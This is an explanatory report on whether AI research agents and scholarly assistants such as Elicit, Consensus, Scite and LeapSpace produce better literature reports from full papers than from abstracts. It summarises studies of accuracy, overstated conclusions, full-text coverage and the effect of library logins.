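### Studies of scholarly search

Few studies seem to cover what agents do with snippets and titles from scholarly searches, and there seems to be no controlled test of how much the missing text matters. The closest work is *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through their public web interfaces.

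In one task, the models received the title and web address of each of 140 freely available papers and had to report five details, including the last sentence of the introduction and the number of figures. They got at least one detail wrong for 72% to 91% of the papers. Their most common error was giving text from the abstract instead of the introduction. Wu and colleagues think this happened because abstracts often appear in search snippets. Some of the captions the models reported came from other web pages.

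The models also made errors by relying on titles. When asked for papers that used reinforcement learning to improve video-generating diffusion models, GPT-4o returned *Diffusion Reward: Learning Rewards via Conditional Video Diffusion*. The title contains many of the right words, but the paper is about something else. When the researchers told GPT-4o to search the content and verify its answer, it identified the error and found a more relevant paper.

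Wu and colleagues also asked the models to check claims about three papers at a time. The models got at least one of the three wrong in 12% to 18% of cases through the web interfaces, but in only 1% to 3% when the researchers supplied the full texts through the developers' APIs. Missing text probably explains part of the difference, but the web versions also retrieved many pages that nobody had asked for, which may have confused the models.

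The researchers inferred the role of snippets from the answers and the sources displayed beside them, without a full trace of what each model received. Their follow-up suggests that the failures depended heavily on the product. GPT-5 failed on 73% of papers in the five-detail task when used through the web interface, but as an agent with search tools and up to ten tool calls, it got 88% to 92% of its answers right.

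## Does reading the full text produce better reports?

Wu and colleagues changed the interface as well as the amount of text. A fairer test would give one model the same papers twice, once as abstracts and once in full, and change nothing else. The few studies close to this design suggest that the benefit of full text depends on what the report needs.

| What the report needs | Does full text help? |
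|---|---|
| An exact value or condition | Probably a lot |
| Proper limits on a conclusion | Yes, especially if the prompt asks for them |
| The main finding | Little |
| A list of relevant papers | Little, if at all |
| A verdict where studies disagree | Strong models may gain a little; weak ones can lose |

### Exact values

Sun and Peng provide some of the strongest evidence for reading the full text. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 18 magnetic materials in three set-ups. The model answered from memory, answered using the abstracts from a single search (a median of 67 per material), or ran as an agent, MagTrace, which searched four databases repeatedly and could read up to 20 freely available papers per material.

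| Part of the score (0 to 1) | Weight | Memory | One search, abstracts only | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct magnetic orders | 45% | 0.536 | 0.743 | 0.874 |
| Detail | 25% | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.730 |
| Most confident answer is current | 15% | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| Citations | 15% | 0.425 | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| Total | | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 |

With only abstracts, the model usually named the right kind of magnetic order, but 85% of the orders it gave lacked the vector that describes how the pattern repeats, compared with 50% for the full agent. A physicist can't start a calculation from "antiferromagnetic" alone, so many of the abstract-based answers were correct but not much use for this purpose.

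The high detail score for answers from memory is misleading. Sun and Peng could score detail only where an answer matched a known order, and the model's answers from memory did so for only 15 of the 18 materials, presumably the ones it knew best.

The rise from 0.676 to 0.839 (a gain of 0.163, 95% interval 0.102 to 0.229) doesn't measure the effect of reading alone, because the full agent also used more databases and searched many times. Sun and Peng say they can't separate these causes. The agent also received extracts rather than whole papers, since its reading tool passes on at most 8,000 characters of relevant text from each one.

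Newer models may need the extra material less. Sun and Peng repeated the experiment with three of them, and the full agent had the highest average score each time. But with two of them, its lead over memory alone was small enough to be chance, and memory alone scored higher than the single search.

The score may also understate the benefit of reading the full text, because the model that judged the citations had only abstracts and couldn't confirm details that appear only in the body of a paper.

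### How the smoothing score works

Singha Roy and colleagues studied whether full text has a different benefit, keeping an agent from overstating its conclusions. They call this kind of overstatement "smoothing". A conclusion is smoothed if it draws on several pieces of evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of it, but the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

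Suppose one trial found that the invented drug trelozine prevented migraine in adults, and another found no benefit in adolescents. If a report cites both trials for the sentence "Trelozine prevents migraine", it omits the difference between the age groups. An ordinary citation check might still pass the sentence, because the first trial supports it.

The scoring has four main steps:

1. A language model picks out the report's main conclusions, keeping their stated confidence and scope.
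2. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches the full text of every document the report cites for evidence in its favour, while a "skeptic agent" looks for anything that limits or contradicts it.
3. The system groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe.

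They found that agents commonly combined findings that researchers had tested only separately, extended a result beyond the setting where it was shown, or used conclusive phrases such as "definitively proves". Questions about which of two approaches is more promising seemed to encourage these patterns, since they push the agent to pick a side.

On ResearcherBench, 29% of Luna's conclusions, 60% of Sonnet 5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's scored 3 or more. Smoothing happens even when an agent has little evidence to condense. QUEST drew on only about 10 documents per report, one of the smallest amounts in the study, yet 55% of its conclusions were materially smoothed.

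To check the judge's scores, two people scored 73 conclusions using the same rubric, without knowing which system had written them. Their scores were identical for 58% of the conclusions and within one point for 96%. The judge's scores matched the first person's about as often (56% identical, 93% within one point).

However, that person gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. Material smoothing may therefore be less common than the judge's scores indicate. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because the same judge scored them all.

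### Full documents, instructions or both

Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the ResearcherBench questions again under different conditions. In some runs the model searched the web as before. In others it couldn't search, but its prompt contained the full text of every document its earlier report had cited. Half of the conditions added instructions to calibrate claims, meaning to make them no stronger than the evidence allows.

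| Condition | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and calibration instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and calibration instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination lowered both rates by more than the sum of the two separate effects, which would have brought Luna's down to about 20% and Sonnet 5's to 34%. A likely reason is that a model can't mention a limitation it hasn't seen, and may leave out one it has seen unless the prompt asks for it.

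The instructions alone helped Sonnet 5 more than the documents alone. If a developer made it open every paper but kept the ordinary prompt, it would probably still overstate about half of its conclusions. For Luna, neither change alone had a clear effect, since the confidence intervals for the average scores overlapped with the original setup's.

One question asked how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. After a web search, a model concluded that protection of old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The judge gave this conclusion a 4, because the cited documents contained evidence that freezing also works. When the model was given the documents and instructions, it listed both freezing and softer constraints as options, and the judge gave this answer a 1.

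The experiment differs from practice because the models were given the right documents and didn't have to search for, choose or open them. Nobody has shown that an agent told to open more papers during an ordinary run would improve by the same amount. The judge also relied on evidence from the cited documents, so it couldn't detect an important paper that the report had missed or a mistake in one that it cited.

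Singha Roy and colleagues also tested whether full text improved the reports by another standard, a set of criteria written by experts. They asked both models to revise their ResearcherBench reports without further searching, and GPT-5 scored the results against those criteria.

| Material supplied for the revision | Luna (draft: 68.3) | Sonnet 5 (draft: 64.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | +0.4 | +1.1 |
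| All cited documents in full | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Evidence found by the support and skeptic agents | +4.4 | +12.0 |

Revising the reports with nothing new made them at least 1.5 times as long but barely raised their scores, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gains in the other rows.

The extracted evidence worked at least as well as the full documents and was only a tenth to a fifth as long. Reading the documents was still necessary, because the support and skeptic agents had to go through all of them to find that evidence. The result suggests that a good way to make extracts is to draft a conclusion first and then have a second model look for evidence for and against it. Such an extract is less likely to leave out a problem that the agent's questions didn't cover.

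### The main finding

The strongest evidence that abstracts are enough comes from *Affinage*, which summarises what is known about individual genes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the abstracts and keeps only findings that experiments directly support, then Claude Opus 4.8 writes a short account from them.

The developers reran the reading stage on 100 genes, using full papers where they could get them. For the 76 genes that had a substantive account in both runs, the number of findings rose from 925 to 1,075, an increase of 16.2%, or about two per gene. The reading stage used about 15 times as many tokens. A judge comparing the finished accounts preferred the full-text version 20 times and the abstract version 24 times, and called 33 ties.

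This is good evidence that abstracts suffice for short accounts like these, but it doesn't show that full text adds nothing of value. The developers could get the full text of fewer than half of the cited papers. The writing stage also left little room for what the full text added. Its accounts are meant to be about as long as the entries in UniProt, a protein database, and its instructions ban hedging from the main text and put open questions in a separate field.

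The judge, an open model called Prometheus-8x7b, was unlikely to detect the missing material anyway, because its task was to decide which account the retrieved papers supported better. An account that left out an important condition could still tie with one that included it, as long as the papers supported the claims it contained. In a related task, the developers found that the same model tended to check a claim with several citations against only the first.

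Reading the full text may also raise the total cost by much less than a factor of 15. Affinage covered 19,293 genes for $2,505, and writing cost about 2.4 times as much as reading. If the reading cost rose fifteenfold and the writing cost stayed the same, the total would be roughly $13,000, or about five times as much. That might be worth paying if users need experimental details.

Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, also favour abstracts. They had two models write plain-language summaries of biomedical papers from either the abstract or the whole article. Summaries written from abstracts scored better on average across 11 automatic measures, for both models and both collections of papers. Fine-tuning the models (training them further for this task) and running them was 4.7 times faster with abstracts.

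The models were tiny, with 0.8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and some of them probably couldn't handle the longer input. Articles in one collection averaged 14,046 tokens, compared with 217 for their abstracts. When the larger model was trained on full articles from the other collection, its summaries shared little wording with the human-written ones, scoring 0.085 on a measure of overlap, compared with 0.405 when it was trained on abstracts.

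Only three of the 11 measures in the average concern factual consistency. Four concern readability, and four concern similarity to a human-written summary. On two of the three factual measures, contrary to the average, the smaller model did better with full text after fine-tuning. In the collection with the longer articles, it scored 0.99 with full text and 0.67 without it on one measure, and 0.96 and 0.71 on the other.

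Even those measures check only whether the summary agrees with its source. A summary that copied a few sentences and left out the paper's main limitation could score very well. Evgin and colleagues make a reasonable case for using abstracts when a very small model has to write something readable, but their results provide little evidence about the much larger models in research agents.

### Finding relevant papers

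Reading more of each paper seems to help least when the task is to find papers. *ScholarCatalyst* gives a system a research project's initial question and asks it to find earlier papers that the project's authors say helped them or could have. The main measure, Recall@20, is the share of those papers that appear in the system's top 20.

The developers varied how much of each retrieved paper a GPT-4.1 agent read, using 50 broad questions and 50 narrower ones. Reading beyond the abstracts changed Recall@20 by at most 0.04. On the narrower questions, the agent's best reading policy reached 0.50, while the search tool without an agent reached 0.55.

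Information about what to search for made a much bigger difference. Another agent, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, had its recall on the broad questions rise by 0.35 when the developers gave it the finished project's bibliography. They conclude that the hard part is knowing what to look for, not understanding the papers already found.

With so few questions, a change of 0.04 could easily be chance, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. The labels also covered only a prepared list of candidate papers, so an agent that found a useful paper outside that list would probably get no credit for it. Still, the result supports the usual practice of screening many papers by abstract and reading in full only those the report will rely on.

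### Studies that disagree

A report often has to combine several studies with conflicting results. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on this task in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, using 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They gave the models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

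The best models usually did better with full text than with abstracts alone. DeepSeek R1, for example, gained 4.8% in accuracy. Most of the weakest models did worse with full text, and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, was 24.8% more accurate with only abstracts.

The most likely explanation is that weak models handle long inputs badly. Accuracy fell as the studies got longer, except among models with more than 100 billion parameters. HuatuoGPT's context window was so small that it had to read long material in pieces, revising its answer after each. It also gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time, and Polzak and colleagues counted the rest as wrong, so some of its drop in accuracy with full text may come from failing to follow the answer format.

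Full text probably helps a strong model more than this test shows. Only 114 of the 329 studies had full text available, so the models saw the same abstract in both conditions for the other 215. Polzak and colleagues also dropped questions that the available text couldn't answer, most often because the abstracts left out the outcome or its statistics, and the body of the paper would have mattered most for those questions.

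The models didn't treat weak evidence with caution even when they had the full paper. One question, which none of the 24 models answered correctly, was whether daily testing of pupils' and staff's school contacts led to more or fewer Covid infections than ten days of isolation. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem. It also relied on a figure for infections with symptoms, though the question covered all infections.

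DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. The comparison is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues used the same model to decide what each study showed. But the gap fits the Covid example, in which the model repeated a study's result instead of questioning it.

Telling models to consider the quality of each study didn't consistently help, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Instructions did help in the smoothing experiment, but the prompt here also made the model summarise each article first and answer from its summaries. Fischer and colleagues found that this kind of two-step reading can lose a lot of accuracy. The models were also older than Luna and Sonnet 5, and they had to choose a verdict rather than word a conclusion carefully.

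MagTrace provides a little more evidence on conflicting studies, from three materials whose accepted magnetic order had been replaced by later research. The full agent was no better than the single search at preferring the current order (0.64 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1). For the compound Na₂Co₂TeO₆, the full agent gave the current order more confidence than the old one in only two of six answers, while the model with abstracts did so in all six. Three materials are far too few to show that reading more made the answers worse, but these results show no sign that it helped.

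### Do abstracts make models sound too certain?

If authors state their findings more confidently in the abstract than in the body, an agent that reads only abstracts might report those findings too confidently. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) looked for this difference in eight journals from the publisher MDPI. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly each paper claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

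In six of the journals, the average claim was weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. Claims were sometimes stronger in the conclusion than in the abstract, so an agent that fetches only one more section to check a claim should probably choose the discussion.

Thelwall's study doesn't answer the question in its title, because the model had the whole paper when it rated each section and never wrote a summary from an abstract alone. The model rated abstracts in some fields as more confident, which could plausibly lead to overconfident answers, but nobody measured whether it does. Many papers lacked one of the sections and were excluded, leaving between 16% and 59% of each journal's sample.

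Models don't seem to become more critical when they have the whole paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models rate the quality of 73,489 health and life science articles on a four-point scale, once from the title and abstract and once from the full text. With the full text, the average rose from 2.46 to 2.61 for GPT-OSS 120B and from 2.69 to 2.94 for Gemma 3 27B, and it rose in all 15 journals. The full text may have contained evidence of careful work, but if the models were finding many serious weaknesses left out of the abstracts, at least some of the averages would probably have fallen.

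Agreement with experts can't show whether a model used the full text either. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of 58 articles with a university department's own. The ratings agreed moderately well whether the models had the full text or only the title and abstract. The paper concludes that the models were guessing at quality rather than evaluating it.

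An abstract's wording may influence a model even when the rest of the paper is available. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found that abstracts with phrases such as "the first evidence" received slightly higher ratings, though those papers may have been more original. They also describe an experiment by Kaneko that avoids this problem by repeatedly rewording the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, aiming to keep their meaning, and leaving the rest of each paper unchanged. Three models that assessed the full papers rated them higher after the rewording.

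## What do commercial research assistants read?

Commercial research assistants can get the full text of only some of the papers they cover. The totals they advertise usually count index records, which contain an abstract at most. A product with 200 million records may have the full text of only a small share of those papers.

### How many papers each product covers

Elicit, which finds papers and extracts data from them, covers 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex. Consensus, which answers research questions with cited papers, searches the same three databases. Anthropic's *Consensus*, a guide to using the tool through Claude, puts its total at more than 400 million papers. But Consensus's own page gave 220 million in June 2026, according to Mi's *Features and Limitations of Scite Assistant and Scite MCP*, a post for the University of Hong Kong Libraries.

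These totals may differ mainly because the companies count differently. OpenAlex alone holds 243 million publications, and Elicit's figure is lower after it removes overlapping and incomplete records. A user choosing between the two products would learn little from comparing 138 million with 400 million.

Full-text totals are harder to find. Scite, which classifies how papers cite one another, has full text for 41.2 million of its 306.3 million works (13%), according to figures Mi took from Scite's website. Scholar QA, a research agent from the non-profit Ai2, has roughly 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full texts, according to Fischer and colleagues. R&D World (2026) reports that LeapSpace, from the publisher Elsevier, has roughly 100 million abstract records and more than 20 million full texts.

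Elicit's corpus page gives no full-text total. In an undated email to users, Elicit said it had begun to use the full text for 40% of the papers in an average report, up from 30%. The report relied on abstracts for the other 60%. The 40% isn't comparable with Scite's 13% because it covers only papers included in a report, while Scite's figure covers a whole index.

A dash in the table below means that the makers' pages and library guides used for the table don't cover that point. The maker may have published the answer elsewhere.

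| Product | Records | Full texts | If full text is missing | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 138 million | No total; 40% of papers in an average report | Uses title and abstract | A label on each paper |
| Consensus | 220 million or 400 million, depending on the source | – | Has only the abstract | – |
| Scite | 306.3 million | 41.2 million | – | Why Scite chose each reference |
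| Undermind | 200 million | No total; fetches open-access PDFs | Uses the abstract | – |
| SciSpace (developers' interface) | – | – | Returns an error code with the reason | Depends on the application |
| LeapSpace | About 100 million | More than 20 million | Has the Scopus abstract | How each source supports the claim |
| Scopus AI | About 100 million in Scopus | – | – | – |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | About 100 million | 11.7 million | – | Citations in the text |
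| Edison | – | – | – | – |
| Deep research modes of general chatbots | No fixed index | Whatever they can open | – | – |

Scopus AI is an earlier Elsevier assistant. Scopus is a collection of abstracts, with more than 100 million records from over 7,000 publishers, according to Elsevier's *Our commitment to content partners*. An assistant that searched only Scopus would never read the body of a paper.

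Edison's literature agents are derived from PaperQA2, an open system that finds papers and then reads their full text. Fischer and colleagues adopted the same approach for their own assistant. PaperQA2's method doesn't show how many papers Edison's hosted agents can get in full.

Tay's *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* explains that academic tools mostly look papers up in their own databases, while the deep research modes of general chatbots browse the web. A chatbot may therefore find a free copy on an author's website that an academic index lacks, or be blocked by a publisher's login page. The distinction is becoming less clear because Wiley, Scite and Consensus now offer connectors, described by SMU Libraries at Singapore Management University, that let a general chatbot search their databases.

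### What happens when the full text is missing

Elicit's documentation describes the clearest notice, a label on each paper that reads "Full text", "Full text from Library", "PDF link available" or "Abstract only". "PDF link available" means that Elicit found the PDF's address but couldn't download the file, usually because the publisher restricts automated access. Until the user supplies the file, Elicit has no more of that paper than of one labeled "Abstract only".

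Elicit also shows the "Abstract only" label both while it is screening papers by their abstracts, before it has tried to get the full text, and later if that attempt fails. During screening, users therefore can't tell from the label which papers Elicit will be able to read. By the extraction stage, the label marks papers whose full text Elicit couldn't get, and a user who cares about one of them can upload it.

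Library guides' accounts of what Consensus reads are hard to reconcile. Bentley University says Consensus searches titles and abstracts and ranks the top 20 papers. Ranger College Library's *Consensus now has full text access* (2025) describes results as coming straight from the full text. Oklahoma State University Library warns that Consensus has only the abstract for many articles because of licensing and copyright.

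All three descriptions could be right if Consensus ranks papers by their abstracts and then uses the full text when available, or if the guides describe different versions. In Claude, at least, searching and getting the full text are separate tools, so Claude could cite a paper without requesting its full text. None of these descriptions mentions a label in the answer for papers that Consensus had only as abstracts.

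Undermind now gives users a project library and three agents that work with it. Tay (2026) explains in *Undermind.ai platform has been revamped with the Undermind projects feature* that the agents can use the abstract of any paper in the library, or the full text where available. A report on five chosen papers could therefore be based on the full text of two and only the abstracts of the other three.

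Undermind's *AI built for scientific literature* states that "Every citation is verified" but doesn't define "verified". A product with its own index can easily check that a paper exists. Tay describes one method in which the database gives every passage a unique code, the model writes only the code, and ordinary software replaces it with the reference. If the model invents a code, the software finds no match and flags it. This prevents made-up references, but the passage may still not support the claim and may come from an abstract.

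Scite also uses the word "verified", but in its Assistant's list of "Fact checks" the word means that the Assistant classified a reference as relevant to the topic, as Mi explains. A user could easily take it to mean that Scite had checked a claim against the paper.

Scite can also summarise what later publications say when they cite a paper. The summary is useful for learning how a field received the paper, but an agent that used it as evidence of the paper's own findings would be citing the paper secondhand.

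SciSpace offers a literature assistant and an API for developers to build their own. *Papers*, the API's documentation, lists one error code for full text that exists but that the developer has no licence to use, and another for papers with no PDF anywhere. An application can tell its user why the full text is unavailable, or use the abstract without saying so.

Sometimes the application won't have the abstract either, because SciSpace leaves that field empty where a licence forbids redistribution. The record also has a field for a one-sentence machine-written summary. SciSpace warns that this is not a substitute for the abstract, but an application with nothing else may use it as one.

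### LeapSpace, a mixed index

Elsevier launched LeapSpace in January 2026 and added agent features on 25 June. Elsevier's help page *What content does LeapSpace use?* (2026) lists abstracts from Scopus, along with "selected" full-text articles and book chapters. If every full-text item also has a Scopus record, LeapSpace has the full text for about a fifth of its records and only the abstract, or less, for the other 80 million or so.

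Both kinds of text go through the same process, which *How does LeapSpace select and cite references?* (2026) sets out:

1. LeapSpace interprets the question and any limits on date, country or type of document.
2. It searches abstracts and full texts, both by meaning and by exact words.
3. It ranks the results by relevance, with a slight preference for newer papers, and excludes known problem papers where it can.
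4. A second ranking step promotes the sources that most directly support the question, for example those with the strongest methods or clearest findings.
5. It merges near-duplicates and favours a mix of sources.
6. It writes the answer from the sources that remain.

The fourth step has to compare the full text of some papers with only the abstracts of others. A full text contains far more about methods than an abstract does, which should help a well-run study whose full text LeapSpace holds. But an abstract can seem clearer because the authors left out the qualifications, so a search for clear findings could favour a paper for which LeapSpace has only the abstract. Elsevier's description doesn't mention any adjustment for this.

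Suppose LeapSpace has the full text of one trial of trelozine, an invented drug, but only the abstract of another, and a user asks how well people tolerate the drug. In the final step, LeapSpace might answer, "In one trial, 13% of participants stopped taking trelozine because of side effects, but in another it was generally well tolerated." Each half accurately reports the text LeapSpace had.

A reader would conclude that the trials disagree, though the second trial may have had just as many dropouts and reported them in a table that LeapSpace never received. A reader could also miss a real disagreement between two trials because both abstracts use the same reassuring phrase.

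A mixed index also affects which papers the user sees. If neither abstract mentions dizziness, a search for "trelozine dizziness" can find that word only in the first trial. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A search for the phrase "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full text. The two also include different publications, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap.

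When the user selects a reference, LeapSpace opens a "Trust Card" that briefly explains how the source supports the claim and now also shows the exact passage. If the passage comes from a table of side effects, the user can tell that LeapSpace had at least part of the paper's body. If it comes from the abstract, LeapSpace may have had only the abstract or more of the paper, and a label like Elicit's would show which.

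LeapSpace's new Writing Coach splits a user's draft into claims, tags each one as supported, mixed or contradicted, and counts the references on each side, according to R&D World. If the tool has only the abstracts of some papers, it could make a claim look better supported than it is, because abstracts often omit null results, as in Lockyer and colleagues' wound care trials.

### Licences and open access

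Much of the full text that commercial research assistants read comes from open-access papers. Elicit, for example, uses the complete paper if it is free to read. It also lists Elsevier, Wiley and journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet* among the publications it covers, but this only means that it has records of their papers. For a paywalled *Nature* article, Elicit has just the title and abstract unless the user provides more.

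Publishers can also license their text to a product. De Gruyter Brill allows Consensus to index and analyse the full text of its journals, but not to train models on it. Elsevier has similar agreements with other publishers for LeapSpace. A product's full-text coverage therefore depends partly on its business agreements, and two products may both have a record of a paper when only one can read the full text.

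These agreements could also bias the results. LeapSpace's index includes journals from Elsevier and from publishers that have signed up. A full article gives a search many more passages to match than an abstract does, so papers from these publishers may rank higher even if the ranking ignores who published them. This is an inference from how such searches work, and the size of the effect would have to be tested.

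A licence may let the assistant use text that the user can't open. When LeapSpace cites another publisher's full text, it links to that publisher's website, where the user needs a subscription to read a paywalled article. The passage on the Trust Card may then be all the user can check, and it won't include a qualification that appears two paragraphs later in the article.

### Library logins and uploads

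A user with a subscription can often supply some of the full texts that an assistant can't get itself. Elicit's browser extension fetches papers through the user's institution, and companies can connect their subscriptions to Elicit. A user can also upload a PDF, which Elicit matches to the paper's entry in the search results. Undermind similarly fetches open-access PDFs itself and leaves the user to upload the rest.

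Anthropic's *Literature access* describes in unusual detail how Claude Science, the company's application for researchers, looks for the full text of a paper. Claude first looks for an open copy through Unpaywall, Semantic Scholar and PubMed Central. It then tries full-text links from Crossref, a registry of publications, then any publisher routes for which the user has keys, then the user's library proxy, and finally the publisher's page. It saves any file it retrieves into the session.

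None of the keys bypasses a paywall. For example, Anthropic specifies that the Elsevier route requires a subscription, a key and an institutional token. The proxy route sends links through the user's library, using the library's proxy address and the cookie from a logged-in session.

Claude can use Unpaywall, one way of finding free papers, only if the user agrees to share a contact email. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on different texts, and both answers may be free of mistakes.

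Researchers who use these products for a published review should report how many of the included papers the product had in full. Elicit's suggested wording, that it "provides access to over 138 million academic publications", leaves this out, and a reader could take it to mean full papers. The statement would be more informative if researchers added that number and said whether they used the browser extension.

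### A test with 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues measured how much a library login changes what an agent finds. They started from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review's search for that exact phrase found 102 articles, published between 1968 and 2023. In July and August 2026, they gave five tools the same prompt and counted how many of the 102 articles each one named.

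They reran two of the tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, after logging in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Both are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use a browser where the user is logged in.

| Tool | First search | After library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 | 82 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 15 | 79 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
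| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude's research mode | 7 | Not tested |

Before the login, Codex found nearly three times as many articles as Claude Code. After the login, the difference was only three articles. Most of the gap disappeared with access, so the pre-login counts alone could make Codex look much better at searching than it was.

The five tools together found 57 articles in the first searches. The first column ranks the deep research modes poorly, partly because the researchers didn't control login and browser settings the same way for every tool. Also, Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so some of the other 19 may have been correct.

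Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, which published 62 of the 102 articles. Among these, Codex rose from 21 articles to 53, and Claude Code from 12 to 53. Among the other 40, Codex rose only from 21 to 29, but Claude Code rose from 3 to 26.

Subscriptions may not explain all of that second rise, because logging in also got the agents past some websites that had blocked them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Codex, which wasn't blocked, found 8. Al Kalbani and colleagues note that their test can't separate the effect of subscriptions from that of getting past blocks. The distinction may not matter much to a user, but a developer would need it to decide whether to arrange a licence or fix how the agent connects.

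Even with a login, a search can't match phrases in the body of older articles in the journal *Weather*, because Wiley provides the body only as a scanned image for articles from before about 2005. After the login, Claude Code found only 39% of the articles published before 2000, compared with 93% of those from 2020 onwards. Codex found 72% and 74%, respectively.

A login would probably help less with an ordinary review than the benchmark suggests. The prompt required evidence that the exact phrase appeared in each article, and 84 of the 102 articles mention it only in passing. An agent often needs the full text to find such a mention, but someone reviewing the science of the Spanish plume could leave out most of those articles. The agents also missed articles that mattered, however, as each tool's first search found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the pattern substantially.

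The study covered one topic and ran each tool once under each condition, so chance may explain some of the differences. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 79, but the same login might add far fewer articles in a field where most papers are free. The counts also cover articles that the agents found and named, and an agent can confirm that a phrase appears in a paper without reading the rest of it.

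### How accurate are the answers?

Makers publish their own figures, but these measure different things. Undermind reports that its search found 73% of the relevant papers for 23 research goals within ten minutes, while four set-ups of general models with web search found between 29% and 39%. This measures how well it finds papers rather than how well it reads them, and the chart stops at ten minutes, so it doesn't show whether slower systems would find more with extra time.

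Elicit extracts data from a paper's full text if it can and from the abstract if not, according to a guide from the Colorado School of Mines. The guide also gives Elicit's rule of thumb that about 90% of the information it shows is accurate, but has no separate figures for full text and abstracts. If Elicit were right 95% of the time with full text and 85% with abstracts, an even mix would still average 90%.

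Fischer and colleagues recount that PaperQA2's developers reported 66.0% accuracy on a set of literature questions, compared with 67.7% for nine human experts. The human figure has a margin of about 12 points either way. Elsevier's most prominent number is about time saved, not accuracy. In its own survey of 556 LeapSpace users, 97% said the product saved them time, according to R&D World.

Independent tests are smaller. Mi asked Scite Assistant about open-access trends in academic libraries. The assistant cited a paper on measuring physical performance in people with a rare joint condition and described it as a general synthesis of open-access trends and library policy. The title alone would have been enough to rule the paper out. One bad answer doesn't show how often Scite makes such errors.

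Al Kalbani and colleagues tested extraction more systematically by giving Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM the PDFs of all 102 articles. For each one, the tools had to supply a quotation and judge whether the article discussed the Spanish plume or only mentioned it.

| Tool | Word-for-word quotations | Passing mentions wrongly classed as substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 of 100 | 66 of 84 (79%) |
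| Claude Code | 101 of 101 | 34 of 84 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 94 of 101 | 65 of 84 (77%) |

All three tools identified the 18 articles that discussed the pattern substantially, but they also overstated how much many other articles discussed it. An accurate quotation is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has correctly assessed how important a topic is to a paper. The researchers took the published review's classifications as correct, though another expert might have classified some articles differently.

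Neither test compares answers based on abstracts with answers based on full text, so neither shows how much less accurate a product is when it has only the abstract. Mi doesn't report how much of the irrelevant paper Scite had, and Al Kalbani and colleagues supplied every article in full.

Uploading the right papers also didn't guarantee that quotations came from them. When the three tools synthesized the 102 articles, NotebookLM included two direct quotations. It gave the wrong page for one. It attributed the other to an article on windstorms in France, but the sentence appears word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript, not in the article.

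## How well can a language model guess a study's results without reading it?

A model that has only a paper's title or abstract can guess at findings that neither contains. Researchers have tested how good these guesses are, mostly to find out whether models could help scientists choose which experiments to run. Models beat human experts in some tests and get about four in five answers wrong in others. Much of the difference comes from what the models have to do in each test.

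### Four tasks called "prediction"

In the invented trelozine trial, the drug reduced migraine by 0.8 days a month more than placebo did. A researcher could use at least four methods to test whether a model can predict that result.

| Task | Question about trelozine | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between a real and an altered abstract | Is this the real abstract, or is it the copy in which trelozine did no better than placebo? | 50% |
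| Pick the better of two methods | Which prevents more migraine, trelozine or an older drug? | 50% |
| Give the direction of an effect | Did trelozine raise or lower the number of migraine days? | 50%, or more if most results go the same way |
| Give the size of an effect | By how many days a month? | Close to 0% |

A high score on one task is poor evidence of skill at another. A model could do well at predicting the direction of an effect by answering "lower" for every drug trial, since investigators rarely run a large trial of a drug they expect to make patients worse. That answer wouldn't help it choose between two drugs that both work, or distinguish an effect of 0.8 days from one of 2 days. Choosing between abstracts also gives the model far more information, because one of the two texts states the right answer.

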